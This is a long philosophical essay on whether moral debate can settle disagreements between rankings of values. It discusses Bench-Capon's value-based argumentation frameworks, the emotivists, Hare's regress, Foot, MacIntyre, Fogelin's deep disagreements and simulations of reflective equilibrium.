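Some arguments state facts. Bench-Capon treats fact as a special value that every audience ranks highest, because rejecting a fact in favour of a value one cares about is wishful thinking. Atkinson and Bench-Capon defend this with the philosopher John Searle's idea that beliefs have to fit the world, whereas people act to make the world fit what they want. Rational people with the same information can therefore still want different things. A moral realist would object that beliefs about value have to fit something too, but she can still use the model to work out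 what follows from each ranking.

We can find what an audience should accept by first removing every attack that fails for that audience. We then accept the arguments that nothing now attacks, discard the arguments they attack, and repeat until no arguments are left. This always gives exactly one position if the framework contains no loop of attacks in which all the arguments promote the same value. In a loop with two or more values, at least one argument must attack another whose value the audience ranks higher. That attack fails, which breaks the loop.

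Bench-Capon calls an argument "objectively acceptable" if every audience should accept it, "subjectively acceptable" if only some should, and "indefensible" if none should. A person should accept an objectively acceptable argument however she ranks the values, but the argument need not be true. Its status depends on the other arguments in the framework, so adding a new one can change it.

### Hal and Carla

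Bench-Capon's main example comes from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal has diabetes, and an accident that was not his fault has left him without insulin. He is close to a coma when he reaches the home of Carla, who has diabetes too. She is out, so he goes in and uses some of her insulin. Was he justified, and does he owe her compensation? Coleman's version has three arguments:

- A (life): Hal is justified, because a person may use other people's property to save his life.
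- B (property): It is wrong to infringe another person's property rights. B attacks A.
- C (property): If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights. C attacks B.

With two values there are two possible audiences, one that puts life first and one that puts property first. The life-first audience accepts A because A promotes the higher value, so B's attack on it fails. For the property-first audience, B's attack would succeed if B survived, but C also promotes property, so it defeats B, and this audience accepts A too. Both audiences accept C because nothing attacks it. They therefore agree that Hal may take the insulin and that he must compensate Carla, despite their opposite rankings.

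The result changes if everyone knows that Hal has no money and no way of getting any. This fact defeats C for both audiences because everyone ranks facts highest, so nothing defeats B any more. People who put life first still accept A, since B's attack on it still fails, but people who put property first now reject A. The two audiences now disagree about whether Hal may take the insulin, though neither has changed its ranking.

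The two audiences disagreed because they had accepted A for different reasons. Those who put property first relied entirely on the promise of compensation, which those who put life first never needed. A further fact could restore their agreement. If a public fund compensates anyone in Carla's position, there is again an argument from property against B, and both audiences accept A.

A new argument can also create a dispute about one question while leaving people in agreement on another. The legal scholar George Christie did not want to insist on compensation, and he added an argument based on life:

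- D (life): If Hal were too poor to pay, he should still be allowed to take the insulin, because nobody should die because they are poor. And since a poor Hal would not have to pay, a richer Hal should not have to either. D attacks C.

Both audiences still accept A. But D defeats C only for people who put life first, so the two audiences now disagree about whether Hal must pay. The last step of D is doubtful, since we can excuse a debtor who has nothing without excusing one who is rich. The framework does not represent this weakness, because it records only which arguments D attacks. Someone who notices the weakness has to add another argument.

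Bench-Capon then considers how someone might resist Christie. The obvious reply is that poverty is no defence for theft, since the law prosecutes starving people who steal food. Call this E. It promotes property and attacks D, and A attacks it in turn. E is useless against people who put life first, because its attack on D fails for them. People who put property first do not need it, because C already withstands D. To move people who put life first, the critic needs an argument based on life:

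- F (life): Hal is endangering Carla's life by taking her insulin. F attacks A. C attacks F, on the grounds that Carla's life is not in danger if Hal compensates her properly.

Contrary to what one would expect, only people who rank property above life now accept A, the argument that Hal may save his own life. People who put life first accept D, which defeats C, so nothing defeats F and they reject A. For people who put property first, D's attack on C fails, so C defeats both B and F, and they accept A.

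In the usual version of the story, Hal checks that Carla has plenty of insulin before he takes any. This fact, G, defeats F for everyone, so both audiences accept A again.

| Arguments in the framework | Accepted if life comes first | Accepted if property comes first |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, C | A, C |
| A, B, C, and the fact that Hal cannot pay | A, B, the fact | B, the fact |
| A, B, C, D | A, B, D | A, C, D |
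| A, B, C, D, E, F | B, D, E, F | A, C, E |
| A, B, C, D, E, F, G | A, B, D, G | A, C, E, G |

If someone denies that Carla has plenty of insulin, and nobody can check, people who put life first will accept or reject A depending on whether they believe she has plenty. Bench-Capon notes that a determined critic can choose whichever answer suits them, so anyone hoping to persuade the critic needs to settle the facts first.

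### Answering an objection in its own terms

If a listener accepts an objection because she ranks its value above that of the argument it attacks, a reply works only if it promotes a value she ranks at least as high as the objection's. C works on people who put property first because it is an argument about property. A second argument about saving Hal's life could not defeat B for them, and people who put life first don't need one because B's attack on A already fails for them.

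Agreement across all rankings is possible only when some arguments share a value. If every argument promoted a different value, some audience would rank the value of any given attacker highest, and no other argument could defeat that attacker.

Whether audiences with different rankings agree also depends on how the values are arranged among the arguments. *Agreeing to Differ* (Bench-Capon, 2002) gives two examples, each with four arguments in a loop where every argument attacks the next. Two of the arguments promote one value and two promote the other. If the values alternate around the loop, each audience accepts the two arguments that promote its favoured value, so the audiences agree on nothing. If arguments with the same value are next to each other, both audiences accept the same two arguments, even though their rankings haven't changed.

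Ruth and Daniel can use the rule too. Ruth argues from autonomy that the doctor may help the woman because she has asked for help. Daniel objects that helping would end a life. Ruth won't persuade Daniel by repeating that the choice belongs to the woman, because he ranks life above autonomy. She needs an argument from life, such as evidence that other patients will kill themselves sooner if the doctor refuses. That would answer Daniel only if his goal is fewer early deaths.

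Daniel, in turn, could appeal to autonomy. Suppose he shows that the woman is in a depression that will probably lift, and that her request does not express her settled wishes. Ruth's own concern for autonomy would then give her a reason to think the doctor should not help yet. She would agree with Daniel while still ranking autonomy first.

Even on the argument that moral debate is unproductive, debate can correct mistakes of fact and logic within a ranking. But correcting such mistakes is only part of what debate does in these examples. Ruth may have reasoned well from everything she had considered, but not have thought about the depression. Debate can change what people think a doctor should do, even if it can never show which ranking is right. The model shows that people can reach agreement this way, but not how often they do in real disputes.

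### Two court cases and a road-safety policy

Atkinson and Bench-Capon apply the model to old disputes about who owns a hunted animal. In *Young v Hitchens*, an English case of 1844, a commercial fisherman had almost closed his net around some fish when a rival went through the gap and caught them. The court found for the rival because the fisherman had never possessed the fish, and the court thought it should not decide what counts as unfair competition. In *Ghen v Rich*, a Massachusetts case of 1881, a whaler harpooned a whale that later washed ashore. The man who found it sold it, though by local custom he should have reported it and taken a fee. The court found for the whaler, even though he had not possessed the whale either.

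On Atkinson and Bench-Capon's reading, both decisions rest partly on the same value, that courts should not make law. In the fishing case, this counted against the plaintiff, because a ruling for him would have required the court to regulate competition. In the whaling case, it counted in the plaintiff's favour, because whalers already had a settled convention and the court did not want to overturn it. A fact, the existence of a custom, changed the result. These were different courts in different countries, and the model is a later reconstruction of their reasoning, so the cases illustrate it more than they test it.

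Their example of road safety involves more values. A government wants fewer deaths on the roads. It can install speed cameras, which intrude on privacy, or educate motorists, which costs money. Assume that either policy would reduce deaths. The values include life, the public budget and freedom. Atkinson and Bench-Capon work out what the government should do under several rankings:

- If budget comes first, then life, then freedom, it should install cameras. Education costs too much, and saving lives matters more than privacy.
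- If budget comes first, then freedom, then life, it should do neither.
- If life ranks above both budget and freedom, it can defend either policy. Atkinson and Bench-Capon would choose education, because it saves lives without the loss of privacy.

By the same rules, a government that puts freedom first, then life, then budget should also choose education. So people who disagree about whether life or freedom matters more can support the same policy, as long as they all rank the budget last.

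Facts can also change the reason for a policy without changing the policy. If motorists kept speeding despite the cameras, a government that ranks budget first, then life, then freedom should still install them. But its reason would now be the benefit to the budget, presumably from fines.

### Rankings that emerge from a dialogue

The people in these examples already knew their own rankings, but real people often don't. *Agreeing to Differ* describes a game that allows for this. A defender puts forward a claim, a challenger attacks it, and they take turns attacking each other's last argument. A challenger who is about to lose may cancel an attack by declaring that she ranks one value above another, but she must then keep to that ranking for the rest of the game.

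The challenger chooses the ranking of values, so the defender can be sure of persuading her only if every audience should accept the claim. He may have to use arguments that don't convince him. Bench-Capon thinks this need not be insincere, since the defender believes the claim for other reasons.

The game can also test whether someone can hold several claims at once. In the framework with arguments A to F, suppose a challenger insists that Hal must compensate Carla (C) but denies that he may take the insulin (A). To protect C from D, she has to rank property above life. But C then defeats both arguments against A, so she must either accept A or give up C. The defender has shown that neither ranking allows her original combination of views, though not that her ranking is wrong.

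Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2005), in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, follow Searle, who argued that people's ordered preferences usually result from practical reasoning rather than precede it. In their procedure, a person first divides the arguments into those she wants to keep, those she wants to reject, and those she would use if necessary. An opponent then points out attacks on the arguments she wants to keep. She answers each attack by adding one of the optional arguments, ranking one value above another, or both.

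They advise her to commit herself as little as possible. She should first look for an optional argument that defeats the attacker without requiring a new ranking, since each ranking she declares limits her later replies. If she can answer every attack, she has a defensible position and at least a partial ranking that supports it. If she cannot, no ranking supports everything she wanted to keep.

Christie wanted to accept both A, that Hal may take the insulin, and D, that Hal need not pay. Once someone adds E and F, A is acceptable only if property comes first and D only if life comes first, so he cannot keep both. But Carla has plenty of insulin, which defeats F and lets people who put life first accept A as well as D. Christie's view therefore depends on how much insulin Carla has, which he might not have realised before the debate.

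Bench-Capon and colleagues also define when two people with incomplete rankings have "grounds for agreement" about an argument. They do if each could complete her ranking so that she would accept the argument, or if neither could. The completed rankings can differ, so two people may disagree about whether life ranks above property and still have grounds for agreement about Hal.

This work casts doubt on the idea that a person reaches ethical verdicts by consulting a ranked list of values. At least sometimes, she judges cases first and finds out through argument what ranking those judgments commit her to. But this procedure does not show that the ranking is right, because someone who wanted to keep different arguments could follow the same steps and end up with the opposite ranking.

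Atkinson and Bench-Capon distinguish persuasion, in which the listener's ranking determines which arguments succeed, from deliberation, in which people have to decide something together and nobody's ranking has special authority. A committee writing a policy on assisted dying is deliberating, so its members need to find a ranking they can all accept for that purpose, even if some would rank the values differently in their own decisions.

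### What the model assumes

The model gives each argument only one value, and its results can depend on which value someone chooses. In the larger version of Hal's case, C answers the complaint about Carla's property and also the worry about her life, on the grounds that she will be able to replace the insulin. The second answer seems to be about life. If we made it a separate argument that promotes life, and nothing attacked it, it would defeat F for people who put life first, and they would accept A even without knowing how much insulin Carla has. The surprising reversal in the table therefore results partly from how Bench-Capon labelled C.

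Kaci and van der Torre (2007), in *Preference-based argumentation*, allow an argument to promote several values, which makes it less clear what a ranking of values implies. If an argument promotes both life and property, "life ranks above property" cannot mean that every argument promoting life is stronger than every argument promoting property, because that argument would have to be stronger than itself. Kaci and van der Torre distinguish several things that such a ranking could mean, and use default assumptions to derive the most likely order of the arguments. Two people who say that life ranks above property could mean different things by it, and so accept different arguments.

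In Bench-Capon's framework, each audience ranks values in the same order throughout a dispute. This fits poorly with the views of someone like Ross, who thought that keeping a promise only sometimes outweighs helping a stranger. McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues propose a method for autonomous agents in which priorities among values can vary with context. This allows for more ethical views but may make agreement harder to reach, because a ranking that someone declares in one case need not bind her in the next.

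The attacks don't reflect how much is at stake, so if an audience ranks life above property, an argument about a tiny risk to life withstands an argument about the loss of someone's home, as it would under lexical priority. Several arguments from a lower value also cannot combine to defeat one from a higher value. People who weigh their values against each other would often reach different verdicts, and they would debate partly how large the risk and the loss are.

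Bench-Capon assumes that both sides recognise the same arguments and agree about which attack which, but in real disputes they may not. *Towards a Formal Framework for Motivated Argumentation* starts from the idea that people's values influence which claims they use to construct arguments and which conflicts between arguments they see. Daniel may never have thought of the request for help as an argument, and Ruth may not see why ending a life the patient no longer wants counts against helping her. Debate is less certain to succeed in such cases, and it has more to do because each person first has to get the other to recognise an argument.

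The most important limit is that the basic framework takes rankings as given. Suppose the two audiences have considered every argument about Hal, agree that he cannot pay, and still disagree about whether he may take the insulin. The framework traces their disagreement to the ranking of life and property, but gives neither side a reason to change its ranking. Bench-Capon writes that the dispute about taxes, too, "can only be resolved through choosing a preference". In the basic framework, the user supplies the ranking and no argument has a ranking as its conclusion, so such disputes would stay unsettled even if there were excellent arguments for putting life first. They therefore don't support the claim that debate cannot show which ranking is right. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that when a persuader has no argument that works on the listener's own ranking, he must first try to get her to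 accept a different one.

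## The claim that argument stops at first principles

Suppose Ruth and Daniel have heard every argument that works given their own rankings, and they still disagree about the dying woman. To go further, Daniel has to give Ruth a reason to rank autonomy lower. A. J. Ayer, Charles Stevenson and R. M. Hare each gave grounds for thinking he may have none. Together they make the best case for the premise that debate cannot show one ranking to be better than another.

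### Ayer and the need for shared values

Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), argued that moral words add nothing to the factual content of a sentence. Someone who tells a thief that he acted wrongly in stealing money states only that he stole it, and the word "wrongly" expresses disapproval, as a tone of horror would. On his view, the general sentence "Stealing money is wrong" has no factual content, so it is neither true nor false.

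G. E. Moore had already raised a difficulty for theories that tie moral judgments to the speaker's feelings. If one man calls thrift a virtue and another calls it a vice, they seem to disagree, but two people who merely have different feelings about thrift do not contradict each other. A. J. Ayer accepted this and said that people never really dispute about values. He thought that apparent disputes about values are about the agent's motive, the effects of the action or the circumstances. Each person hopes that the other will share his attitude once they agree about the facts, and Ayer thought this usually works because they have had much the same moral education. If it fails, they stop arguing and turn to abuse. Ayer concluded that moral argument is possible "only if some system of values is presupposed", and he challenged doubters to construct even an imaginary counterexample.

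This describes public debate fairly accurately. Most of the reported arguments against the assisted dying bill were about coercion and unreliable prognoses. But Ayer argues that nobody can defend a whole system of values, because calling one system superior is itself a value judgment and so outside the scope of argument. This assumes that value judgments can't be argued about, which is what a critic denies. Ayer's support for the assumption is his theory that a meaningful statement must be either true by definition or testable by experience, which few philosophers still accept. He also allowed people to argue that someone's principles commit him to a particular verdict. Ruth and Daniel share three values and many verdicts, so even on his account they have plenty to argue about.

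### Stevenson on belief and attitude

Stevenson, an American philosopher, thought that people do disagree about values, but not in the way they disagree about facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, he held that people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true, and in attitude when what they want cannot all happen, provided that at least one of them wants to change the other's mind. For example, John's mother thinks football is dangerous and doesn't want him to play. John agrees that it is dangerous but wants to play anyway, so they disagree only in attitude.

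Most moral disputes involve disagreement both about the facts and about what the parties want. A union that wants higher wages and a company that opposes them may also disagree about how much the cost of living has risen or how much the company can afford. The moral dispute continues if they agree on all the facts but still want different things, and it ends if they come to want the same thing, even if they still disagree about the cost of living.

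Facts matter on this account because they can change attitudes. Stevenson counted any factual statement as a reason if the speaker thinks it is likely to change an attitude. His colleague Richard Brandt objected that a man might turn against socialized medicine because supporting it would get him thrown out of his favourite club, and that nobody would think this relevant. Stevenson replied that calling a reason irrelevant is a moral judgment about how the man ought to make up his mind, and that his own theory only describes how people argue. The reply is consistent, but it means that if Ruth and Daniel disagree about which facts are relevant, they have another disagreement in attitude.

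Stevenson concluded only that some moral disputes may have no rational resolution. Whether Ruth and Daniel's dispute is one of them depends on how their attitudes would respond to facts they have not yet considered, and we cannot learn that from a theory about the word "wrong". Stevenson also thought people could sensibly admit that some things they approve of may not be right. He took this admission to express a readiness to change their minds, because they may have missed some reasons. If so, Ruth can doubt her ranking and has a motive to go on arguing, even if Stevenson was right about what moral judgments are.

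### Hare's regress

Stevenson gave no rules for which facts support which moral conclusions. In *The Language of Morals*, Hare (1952) returned moral reasoning to ordinary logic by treating a moral decision as the conclusion of a syllogism, an argument from two premises. The major premise is a principle, such as "Never say what is false", and the minor premise is a factual statement, such as "This remark is false".

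This raises the question of what supports the principle. The British philosopher Philippa Foot (1958), in *Moral Arguments*, sketches the difficulty with the example of stealing. With the steps filled in, it might run like this:

1. Ann says that Tom acted wrongly in taking a neighbour's bicycle, because it was stealing. This fact supports her verdict only if stealing is wrong.
2. Asked why stealing is wrong, she says that it deprives people of things they rely on. This supports her principle only if it is wrong to deprive people of things they rely on.
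3. Asked why that is wrong, she says that it makes people suffer. Now she needs the principle that it is wrong to make people suffer.
4. Asked to defend that principle, she can offer another fact, but she will need another principle to go with it.
5. She cannot go on for ever, so at some point she simply asserts a principle, and someone else may simply deny it.

To derive any principle Pₙ, Ann needs a fact Fₙ₊₁ and a further principle Pₙ₊₁. However long she continues, one principle is left undefended. Foot points out that this protects everyone in a moral argument. Nobody can blame Ann for failing to defend her last principle, since every moral argument has one. She also doesn't have to answer an opponent who starts from a different principle, because if she denies that principle, his facts become irrelevant.

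In his own chapter, Hare says that a complete justification of a decision would describe the decision's effects, the principles it follows and the effects of following them, until it had specified a whole way of life. If someone still asks why he should live like that, "there is no further answer to give him", and he has to decide for himself. Hare denies that such a decision is arbitrary. He thinks it is as well founded as a decision can be, because it takes account of everything that could bear on it. Foot finds this hard to understand, since another person could consider the same facts and reach the opposite conclusion, and both judgments would then be equally well founded.

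Hare also describes people changing their principles in response to particular cases. A learner driver who has been taught always to signal before stopping sees a child run into the road. He keeps both hands on the wheel and stops without signalling, and afterwards he accepts the rule with an exception for emergencies. In the regress about stealing, principles support verdicts but not the other way round, whereas here a judgment about a case leads the driver to revise a principle. So even a principle that nobody has derived from another is open to criticism. Hare later looked for a further check on principles in the requirement that people apply them to everyone in the same position, including themselves.

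### Foot's question

Foot used the name "breakdown" theory for the view that any moral argument may end in an irreconcilable clash because both positions can withstand every argument. She asked how anyone could know this before looking at the arguments. If a man listened to all the evidence that the Earth is round and then asked why he should believe it, we would ask him what was wrong with the evidence. Foot thought it remarkable that philosophers did not ask the same of someone who hears a moral argument and rejects its conclusion.

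She thought they did not ask because they assumed that each person decides which facts count for or against a moral conclusion. She tested this assumption with the word "rude". Calling behaviour rude mildly condemns it, so the word is evaluative in the non-cognitivists' sense. But it correctly describes only behaviour that causes offence by showing a lack of respect, such as pushing someone out of the way or, by convention, keeping one's hat on in another person's house.

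Suppose a man agrees that some behaviour causes this kind of offence but denies that it is rude. We ask what he would call rude, and he says "walking slowly up to a front door". Foot argues that he is no longer talking about rudeness, so he does not have an unusual opinion about it. He could not apologise for his own slow walking, since he would have to admit that it had offended nobody. He also cannot accept the evidence but withhold the conclusion on the grounds that he doesn't yet feel disapproval. Evidence, she says, is not a medicine that people take in the hope that it will work, a remark that counts against Stevenson's view.

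A critic could say that "lack of respect" is already evaluative, so Foot has not started from a pure fact. This may be true of some cases, but it hardly matters for the breakdown theory, because two people who agree on what shows disrespect can still settle whether a guest was rude, even if their premises are evaluative.

Foot admits that someone may reject the concept of rudeness. A man who objects to the practice of praising and blaming people for their manners can agree that a guest caused offence but refuse to call him rude. She says that arguments with such a man about rudeness "would not so much break down as never begin". But if he agrees to discuss whether something is rude, he has to accept the evidence that everyone else accepts.

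### From "rude" to "wrong"

Foot thinks moral words have rules of evidence too. Someone who says that an act is a duty must be able to explain why it matters, for example by mentioning harm or benefit. If people insisted that nobody should look at hedgehogs in the light of the moon, and agreed that the rule was pointless, it would not be a moral rule. Hare had imagined a man who holds, without giving a reason, that torture is permissible. Foot asks how this man would answer the objection that torture does harm. If he thinks that pain benefits its victims in the long run, he has to show how. If he counts only harm to himself, he is no longer discussing morality and should have said so. Even Nietzsche, who wanted more suffering, defended it by linking it to strength and individuality.

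It is much harder to find such rules for "wrong" than for "rude". *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* classes "rude" as a thick concept, along with "cruel" and "honest", and "wrong" as a thin one. Thick concepts combine evaluation and description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains, for instance, that an act is selfish only if the agent gives herself a certain priority over others. By contrast, learning that an act was wrong tells us little about what it was like. Nor can we infer that an act is wrong from the fact that it causes harm, as we might infer that it is rude from the fact that it causes offence, because a shopkeeper who drives a rival out of business by selling better bread harms him without doing anything wrong.

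Foot can rely on a weaker inference. She claims mainly that harm counts as evidence, and says that its exact relation to duty and rightness needs patient study. But such evidence does not settle the dispute about the dying woman. Ruth can point to weeks of pain that the woman does not want, and Daniel to the loss of her life. Both are following Foot's rules, which don't specify how much weight each harm should get. A defender of the premise could therefore claim only that debate can rule out some rankings but cannot choose between the rest. This weaker claim gives up the idea that all rankings are equally defensible, but still applies to most rankings that people actually defend.

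Denis Robinson, in *Reflections on Moral Disagreement, Relativism, and Skepticism About Rules*, gives a reason to doubt that agreement on basic principles would help much. In his example, a bystander saves seventeen deaf children from a runaway trolley by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. Two people who know all this may still disagree about whether it was wrong. If they were arguing about whether the gentle slope at the foot of a hill is "on the hill", they could agree on a convention. In the moral case, a convention would not resolve their disagreement, because each will insist that she understands what "wrong" means and the other does not. Robinson's target is the view that a few fundamental principles fix the meaning of moral words. Foot's claim is looser, so his objection limits what she can do with the claim more than it refutes it.

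Foot's admission about rudeness applies to morality as well. Someone can stop using moral words, and she offers no argument that would persuade him to use them again. But Ruth and Daniel both want to know whether the doctor would be acting wrongly. Other people could refuse to ask that question, but this does not show that Ruth and Daniel's argument must break down.

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argues in *Explanation and Practical Reason* that people rarely reject basic moral principles. Nazis defended mass murder by claiming that their victims were not fully human, had committed terrible crimes or were a mortal danger, rather than by saying that killing people is acceptable. An opponent could therefore show that these excuses were absurd without first proving that killing is wrong. Taylor concludes that moral reasoning should start from what the other person already accepts and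 expose confusion or evasion. This works best against people who are confused or evasive, and if Daniel is clear-headed about his ranking, there may be nothing to expose. Taylor himself describes the two sides in the abortion debate as starting from opposite convictions that each finds self-evident.

Foot thought that moral arguments break down more often than philosophers suppose, and that they do so because one person cannot see what the other is getting at. Understanding may take experience or imagination that no argument can supply.

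### MacIntyre's rival arguments

Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that modern moral debates do end in bare assertion. He gave three examples.

| Debate | Rival arguments |
|---|---|
| War | Modern war cannot be just, because nobody can predict escalation or separate combatants from the innocent. Peace requires deterrence, and so a willingness to fight. Wars between great powers are merely destructive, but wars of liberation are justified. |
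| Abortion | A woman has rights over her own body, which include the embryo. I cannot will that my mother had aborted me, so I cannot consistently deny others the right to life. An embryo is an innocent human being, so abortion is murder. |
| Schools and medicine | Equal opportunity requires public provision and the abolition of private schools and practices. Freedom requires that teachers, doctors and their clients may contract as they wish. |

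MacIntyre thought that rival moral arguments are each valid, or easily made so, but that we have no rational way to weigh their premises against each other because they use different kinds of concept. One argument appeals to equality, for example, and its rival to liberty. He added that the problem also arises when a person reasons alone. If Ruth has no good reason to offer Daniel, she seems to have had none when she made up her own mind.

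His examples depend more on facts than he suggests. The argument for pacifism depends on whether anyone can predict escalation, and the argument for deterrence on whether it prevents wars, so evidence could weaken either. The dispute about schools is closer to being purely about values. Even there, people may be able to rank the options without a common measure, as Ruth Chang's apple pie example showed.

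*Book Review* (2013), a blog post about *After Virtue*, agrees with much of MacIntyre's diagnosis but proposes utilitarianism as the cure, because it measures every moral claim by a single standard. The post also argues that virtue ethics, which MacIntyre preferred, is uniquely bad at settling moral disputes. A common standard would help people who accept it, but someone who thinks rights should not be traded against welfare rejects this one for that reason, and needs an argument for utilitarianism before she can use it.

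MacIntyre did not accept that all moral debate must be like this. He thought that words such as "justice" and "duty" once belonged to larger systems of thought and practice that gave them a settled use, and that modern societies have inherited only fragments of those systems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* summarises his diagnosis as a "culture of emotivism", in which objective-sounding moral language hides arbitrary choices. If he was right, argument fails because of this history, and the premise is false as a claim about all moral debate.

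### Fogelin's deep disagreements

A later version of the claim applies to disagreement in general. Fogelin (1985), in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that people can argue only when they share background commitments. A couple who disagree about whether to buy the fish or the ice cream last can exchange reasons because they both know the local roads and prefer fresh fish and frozen ice cream. People also need shared procedures, such as checking a baseball player's record in an official record book. A disagreement is deep when it comes from a clash between these background commitments, and Fogelin says the conditions for argument then do not exist. A dispute can be heated, or go on forever because someone is stubborn, without being deep.

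One of Fogelin's examples is abortion. People can agree about when the heart starts beating, when a fetus could survive outside the womb, and even that human life is sacred, and still disagree about the moral status of the fetus. One side may believe, as part of a whole religious way of life, that a soul enters the fertilised egg. Another example is racial quotas in affirmative action. Opponents say that quotas help some people who have suffered no disadvantage and burden some who gained nothing from past discrimination. Supporters answer that people suffered discrimination as members of a group, and that one group can owe something to another. Fogelin thinks the dispute depends on whether only individuals have moral claims, and admits he does not see how to settle it.

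Neither of Fogelin's examples is simply a difference in how people rank values. One concerns whether souls exist, and in the other, about quotas, both sides appeal to justice. Fogelin mentions that different preferences can also cause deep disagreement, but he gives no example. Ruth and Daniel have far more in common than the people he describes, though they lack a procedure for deciding which value comes first.

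Turner and Wright (2005), in *Revisiting Deep Disagreement*, distinguish Fogelin's modest claim that argument cannot resolve some disputes from the more radical claim that no rational method can. Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, rejects the radical claim. He holds that if the evidence favours neither side, the rational response may be for both to suspend judgment, which he counts as a resolution. Henderson (2020) replies that this is a weak sense of "resolution", and that Fogelin can be read as asking what common ground people need in order to argue at all. Suspending judgment would also be of limited use to the doctor, who still has to answer her patient.

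Adams (2005), in *Knowing when Disagreements are Deep*, asks how the parties could tell that their disagreement is deep, much as Foot asked how anyone knows that both sides can hold out. Fogelin says that deep disagreements survive all the ordinary criticisms, so the obvious way to find out is to make those criticisms and see whether the disagreement survives. People who stop arguing because they think their disagreement is deep may never discover that they were wrong.

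Barris (2018) defends Fogelin in *Deep Disagreement and the Virtues of Argumentative and Epistemic Incapacity*, arguing that his critics rely on forms of reasoning that a deep disagreement would also call into question. Barris goes further than Fogelin by holding that each side's position is literally unintelligible to the other. That might protect Fogelin's claim from its critics, but it makes the claim less relevant to ordinary moral disputes. Daniel, for example, understands what Ruth means when she says that the woman should decide.

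### Is the regress special to ethics?

Hare's regress, like the one Sextus described, applies to physics as much as to ethics. Fogelin quotes a passage in which Wittgenstein imagines people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist. We could give them reasons to trust physics, but only up to a point, and Wittgenstein writes that "at the end of reasons comes persuasion".

The same difficulty arises in logic. In a story by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts two premises, A and B, but not the conclusion Z that follows from them. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise C, that if A and B are true, Z is true. The tortoise accepts C but still not Z, so Achilles has to add that if A, B and C are true, Z is true, and so on without end. At some point, anyone who reasons has to draw a conclusion without adding the step as another premise.

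This also weakens the argument from Hare's syllogism. Fogelin notes that adding the premise "if r and s, then t" makes any argument from r and s to t deductively valid. So we can always add a principle between "this was stealing" and "this was wrong", but that does not show that the original inference was bad or that it depended on an arbitrary choice.

A defender of the premise might say that scientists, unlike moralists, agree on how to test their theories. Taylor answers with the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued that successive scientific outlooks can differ even about which considerations count as tests. Yet few people doubt that Galileo improved on Aristotle's physics. Taylor adopts MacIntyre's explanation that we can describe the move from Aristotle to Galileo as a gain in understanding, but cannot tell an equally convincing story about the reverse move. Someone could try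 the same with rankings of values, but people change their minds about assisted dying in both directions, and those who change either way can describe it as seeing something they had missed. To use this method, Ruth would have to show that the stories on her side are better.

Physics still differs from ethics. People who trust an oracle presumably want their bridges to stay up, so a physicist can beat the oracle at something they already care about. If the doctor helps the woman to die, the result is good by Ruth's ranking and bad by Daniel's, and further observation may not favour either of them. But this argument is about evidence and does not follow from the regress. It also threatens many philosophical claims, perhaps including the premise itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that critics who want to single out ethics often argue that scientific disagreements tend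 to disappear as evidence and reasoning improve, whereas many moral disagreements are radical and would remain. That is partly a claim about how people actually disagree. Logic has no outside test either, and its first principles cause little worry mainly because nearly everyone accepts them.

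## Ways an argument can change a ranking of values

The regress of reasons shows that people cannot keep deriving principles from higher principles forever, but Hare's learner driver revised his rule without a higher principle. An argument can also show that a ranking of values conflicts with firm judgments about cases, or that the person who holds it would reject it if she were in someone else's position. It can trace the ranking to a cause unrelated to its truth, or prove that the ranking is incompatible with other principles she accepts. A determined opponent can resist each of these arguments, but usually has to give something up to do so.

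### Reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium is the method of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. Rawls named the method, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is the dominant one in moral and political philosophy. It starts from considered judgments, which a person makes when she is calm and reasonably well informed and has nothing to gain or lose. She looks for principles that account for these judgments, and where the two conflict, she may revise either. In the narrow version, she only makes minor corrections to her initial judgments. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology, and she may revise any of her judgments as a result.

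Suppose Ruth is confident that a doctor should not help a healthy thirty-year-old man to die because he is tired of life. If autonomy has lexical priority in her ranking and the man's request is fully autonomous, the ranking implies that the doctor may help. She can give up her judgment about the case, move autonomy down her list, or replace lexical priority with weights. If she chooses weights, she has to check that they still support her verdict about the dying woman. If she was surer of her judgment about the thirty-year-old than of her ranking, she has a good reason to change the ranking, and Daniel could have given her that reason by raising the case.

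Sometimes it is the judgment that gives way. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, describes someone who starts with three judgments:

- A judge must not have an innocent woman executed on false charges, even if rioters will otherwise kill five hostages.
- A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- A bystander must not push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path to save the five.

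She then considers the principle that a person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else. It implies the first and third judgments but contradicts the second. Freivogel uses a formal model that gives each combination of judgments and theory a score:

Z = 0.55A + 0.35S + 0.10F

A measures how well the theory accounts for her current judgments, S how much the theory implies relative to its length, and F how close her current judgments are to her original ones. With these weights, she adopts the principle and decides that the bystander may not divert the trolley. Someone who cared more about staying close to her original judgments might look for a different principle.

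Critics object that people who start from different judgments will end up with different equilibria. Freivogel tested this with 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, each with two random starting points. Among pairs in which both starting points led to a full equilibrium, the two positions were consistent with each other in 7% of pairs at the start and 31% at the end. Complete agreement was less common, occurring in 648 of the 2,444 pairs (27%) in which each starting point led to exactly one equilibrium.

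In a second experiment, Freivogel tried every possible starting point for 30 sets of arguments. In a typical set, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but they led to only about 22 different equilibria, so the method eliminated most combinations of claims. It did not eliminate any single claim, because in all 30 sets every claim belonged to some equilibrium and its negation to another.

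These simulations show that a demand for coherence can bring people closer without any shared first principle. The percentages do not predict how often real people would agree, because the claims were abstract symbols and the simulated people never talked to each other. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) reports a less encouraging result. Every individual in its model reaches an equilibrium, but it is surprisingly hard for a community to converge on a small number of them.

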